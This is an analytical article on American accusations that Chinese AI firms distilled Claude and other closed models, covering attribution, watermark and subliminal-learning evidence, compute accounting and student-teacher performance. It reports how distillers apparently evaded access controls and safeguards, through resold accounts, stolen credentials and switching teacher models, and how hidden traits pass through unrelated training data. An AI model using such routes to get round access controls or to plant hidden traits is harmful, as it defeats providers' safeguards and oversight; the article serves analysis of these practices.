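China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American accusations on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry objected to the phrase "industrial-scale" but did not say whether Chinese developers had trained on Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the American advisory replied to requests for comment. Moonshot and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September report either, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama*.

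In July the ministry also made a counter-accusation that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September it added that the companies' own research reports disclosed this "extensively", as translated in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, but it named no company or report.

The claim is true in at least one case. CTGT, a small laboratory in San Francisco, openly trained a model on DeepSeek's outputs for research. Nvidia also began its long reinforcement-learning experiment with a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. But both used DeepSeek's open-weight models, so neither case involved the covert access to a closed model that Anthropic complained about. Extensive use of the practice by leading American laboratories remains unproven.

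### How far the accusers' records go

Anthropic's logs should be good evidence that somebody sent the requests, but they are weaker evidence of who did. Lawfare describes a market in resold access whose customers include students, academics and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Anthropic reports that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so assigning each exchange to one company must involve some judgement. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", partly because technical data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

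The hardest step is showing that the answers were used for training. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may have seen such use directly, because it says that SenseTime, for instance, had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs. But Anthropic hasn't published the conversations, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and used the accusations in the February post to argue for chip export controls.

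OpenAI also told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security, and Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries. Some Chinese developers therefore probably trained on the outputs of closed American models, though the individual counts are still allegations. Showing that distillation was "the core" of their progress would require comparing the same student model trained with and without the disputed data, and nobody has published such a comparison.

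### Looking for the teacher in the student

Without access to logs, an assessor can look for similarities between the models. Output tests such as Stemma can flag a student model as related to its teacher, but they can't distinguish distillation from copied weights. Similar style is a poor measure of what the student gained. Hetzscholdt cites work by Gudibande and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but closed "little to none" of the gap in factual accuracy outside the subjects they had trained on.

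A model that names the wrong maker was not necessarily distilled from that maker's model. In December 2024 the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that DeepSeek-V3 had identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight replies. The model could have picked up the name from ordinary pretraining, because the web has been full of ChatGPT transcripts since 2022. According to Hetzscholdt, DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that its web data "may contain content generated by advanced models (such as GPT-4)", and denied adding OpenAI's outputs deliberately. A correct answer doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer could easily delete the teacher model's name from the training data.

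Timing can help separate the two explanations. If a student repeats a peculiarity of a teacher released after the student's web data ended, the web can't be the source. A watermark, a statistical pattern in the teacher's choice of words, would be stronger evidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained a student on watermarked text and detected the pattern in the student with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

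The American agencies suggest altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that any ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Hidden traits and a common base

A student model can also inherit traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who call this subliminal learning, instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

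The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues report that these two models started from the same weights.

A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains to reduce the squared difference between their outputs, one small step moves it by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

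Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. If the two models started from different weights, the same Δ would mean something different in each and the argument would fail.

Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence of shared weights than of distillation between rivals. A model that Moonshot pretrained itself would be unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden preferences from unrelated text that Claude generated, though it could still learn anything Claude's answers showed openly.

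CTGT tested whether political censorship would pass from a Chinese teacher model to a student model. According to Semafor, its researchers trained a student intended for financial reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then gave the models 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and had models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge the answers. DeepSeek's model refused sensitive questions or gave answers more favourable to China, but the student did not inherit this behaviour. For example, when asked about the detention camps for Uyghurs, the student described evidence of them, whereas the teacher denied that any existed.

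The study covers one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it says the ones it ships to customers don't use Chinese models. Even so, the student scored well on financial benchmarks without showing its teacher's most recognisable trait, so the absence of such traits is weak evidence that a model wasn't distilled from another.

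### The teacher's missing compute

A student model's training compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. For example, a student the size of Kimi K2.5 might learn from 23 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributes to Moonshot. If each answer has 5,000 tokens, that is 115 billion answer tokens in total. Its hypothetical teacher has 100 billion active parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

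| Work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Student's pretraining, as for Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Student's training on the teacher's answers (6ND) | 2.2 × 10²² |
| Teacher's writing of the answers (2ND) | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Teacher's own training | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Distillation adds less than 1% to the student's compute, even counting the compute the teacher uses to generate the answers. Including the teacher's training would multiply the total by about 80 and count the same training run again for every other student. The European rules also exclude the teacher's training.

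The omission matters most in charts of capability against compute. Suppose the student matches its teacher's score a year later with about an eightieth of the compute. A forecaster could mistake this for an 80-fold improvement in training methods and expect the next developer to repeat it without a teacher. It is safer to mark distilled models on the chart and exclude them from estimates of training efficiency. If there is a version trained without the teacher's answers, forecasters can use its score to work out the compute-equivalent gain from distillation.

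The comparison looks different in dollars than in FLOP. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Fable 5, 115 billion tokens would cost about $5.8 million, slightly more than the estimated $5 million to rent hardware for all of Kimi K2.5's training. Opus was cheaper, and a company using stolen credentials would not pay the list price, so $5.8 million is an upper estimate for answers of that length.

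The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million omits the cost of data they say it obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the final training run of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of building such a model, whether or not distillation was used.

### Whether a student can lead

A distilled model can outperform its teacher on some tests after further training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The training raised the student's average score on two mathematics contests and a coding benchmark from 57.8% to 72.8%. The student then beat R1 on both contests, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters.

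Two mathematics contests are a narrow test, and R1 was probably the better model for most other purposes, but the result shows that a student can outperform its teacher at some tasks. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the reward comes from the checker, so the teacher's ability does not limit the student's. A student can also have several teachers. The agencies allege that DeepSeek drew on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. If one teacher scores 80 in coding and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 in coding and 80 in mathematics, a student that scores 75 in both has a higher average than either.

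A lag behind the alleged teacher model is weak evidence of copying, because a developer working independently with fewer chips might trail by the same amount. The length of the lag isn't very informative either. Anthropic claims that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so collecting the outputs need not take long, and training and testing could account for most of a delay of several months.

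The evidence would be stronger if a developer's gains repeatedly followed a particular teacher's releases in the skills where that teacher had improved, or if its progress slowed when it lost access. Anthropic has been making Claude's reasoning harder to extract, most recently with Fable 5.1, which offers a rough test. If the accused developers depended heavily on that reasoning, they should fall further behind than similar developers that didn't use it. But new chip restrictions could produce the same pattern, and a distiller could hide the effect by changing teachers. Anthropic says that Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

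A distilled model can get the highest score, but that score will overstate how good its base model is. Credit for the latest gain is harder to assign because the teacher's contribution is usually unknown. An assessor can at least record the teacher separately from the parent model and note how strong the evidence is. For Kimi K3, that entry would read "Claude, alleged by Anthropic and American officials, not independently confirmed".
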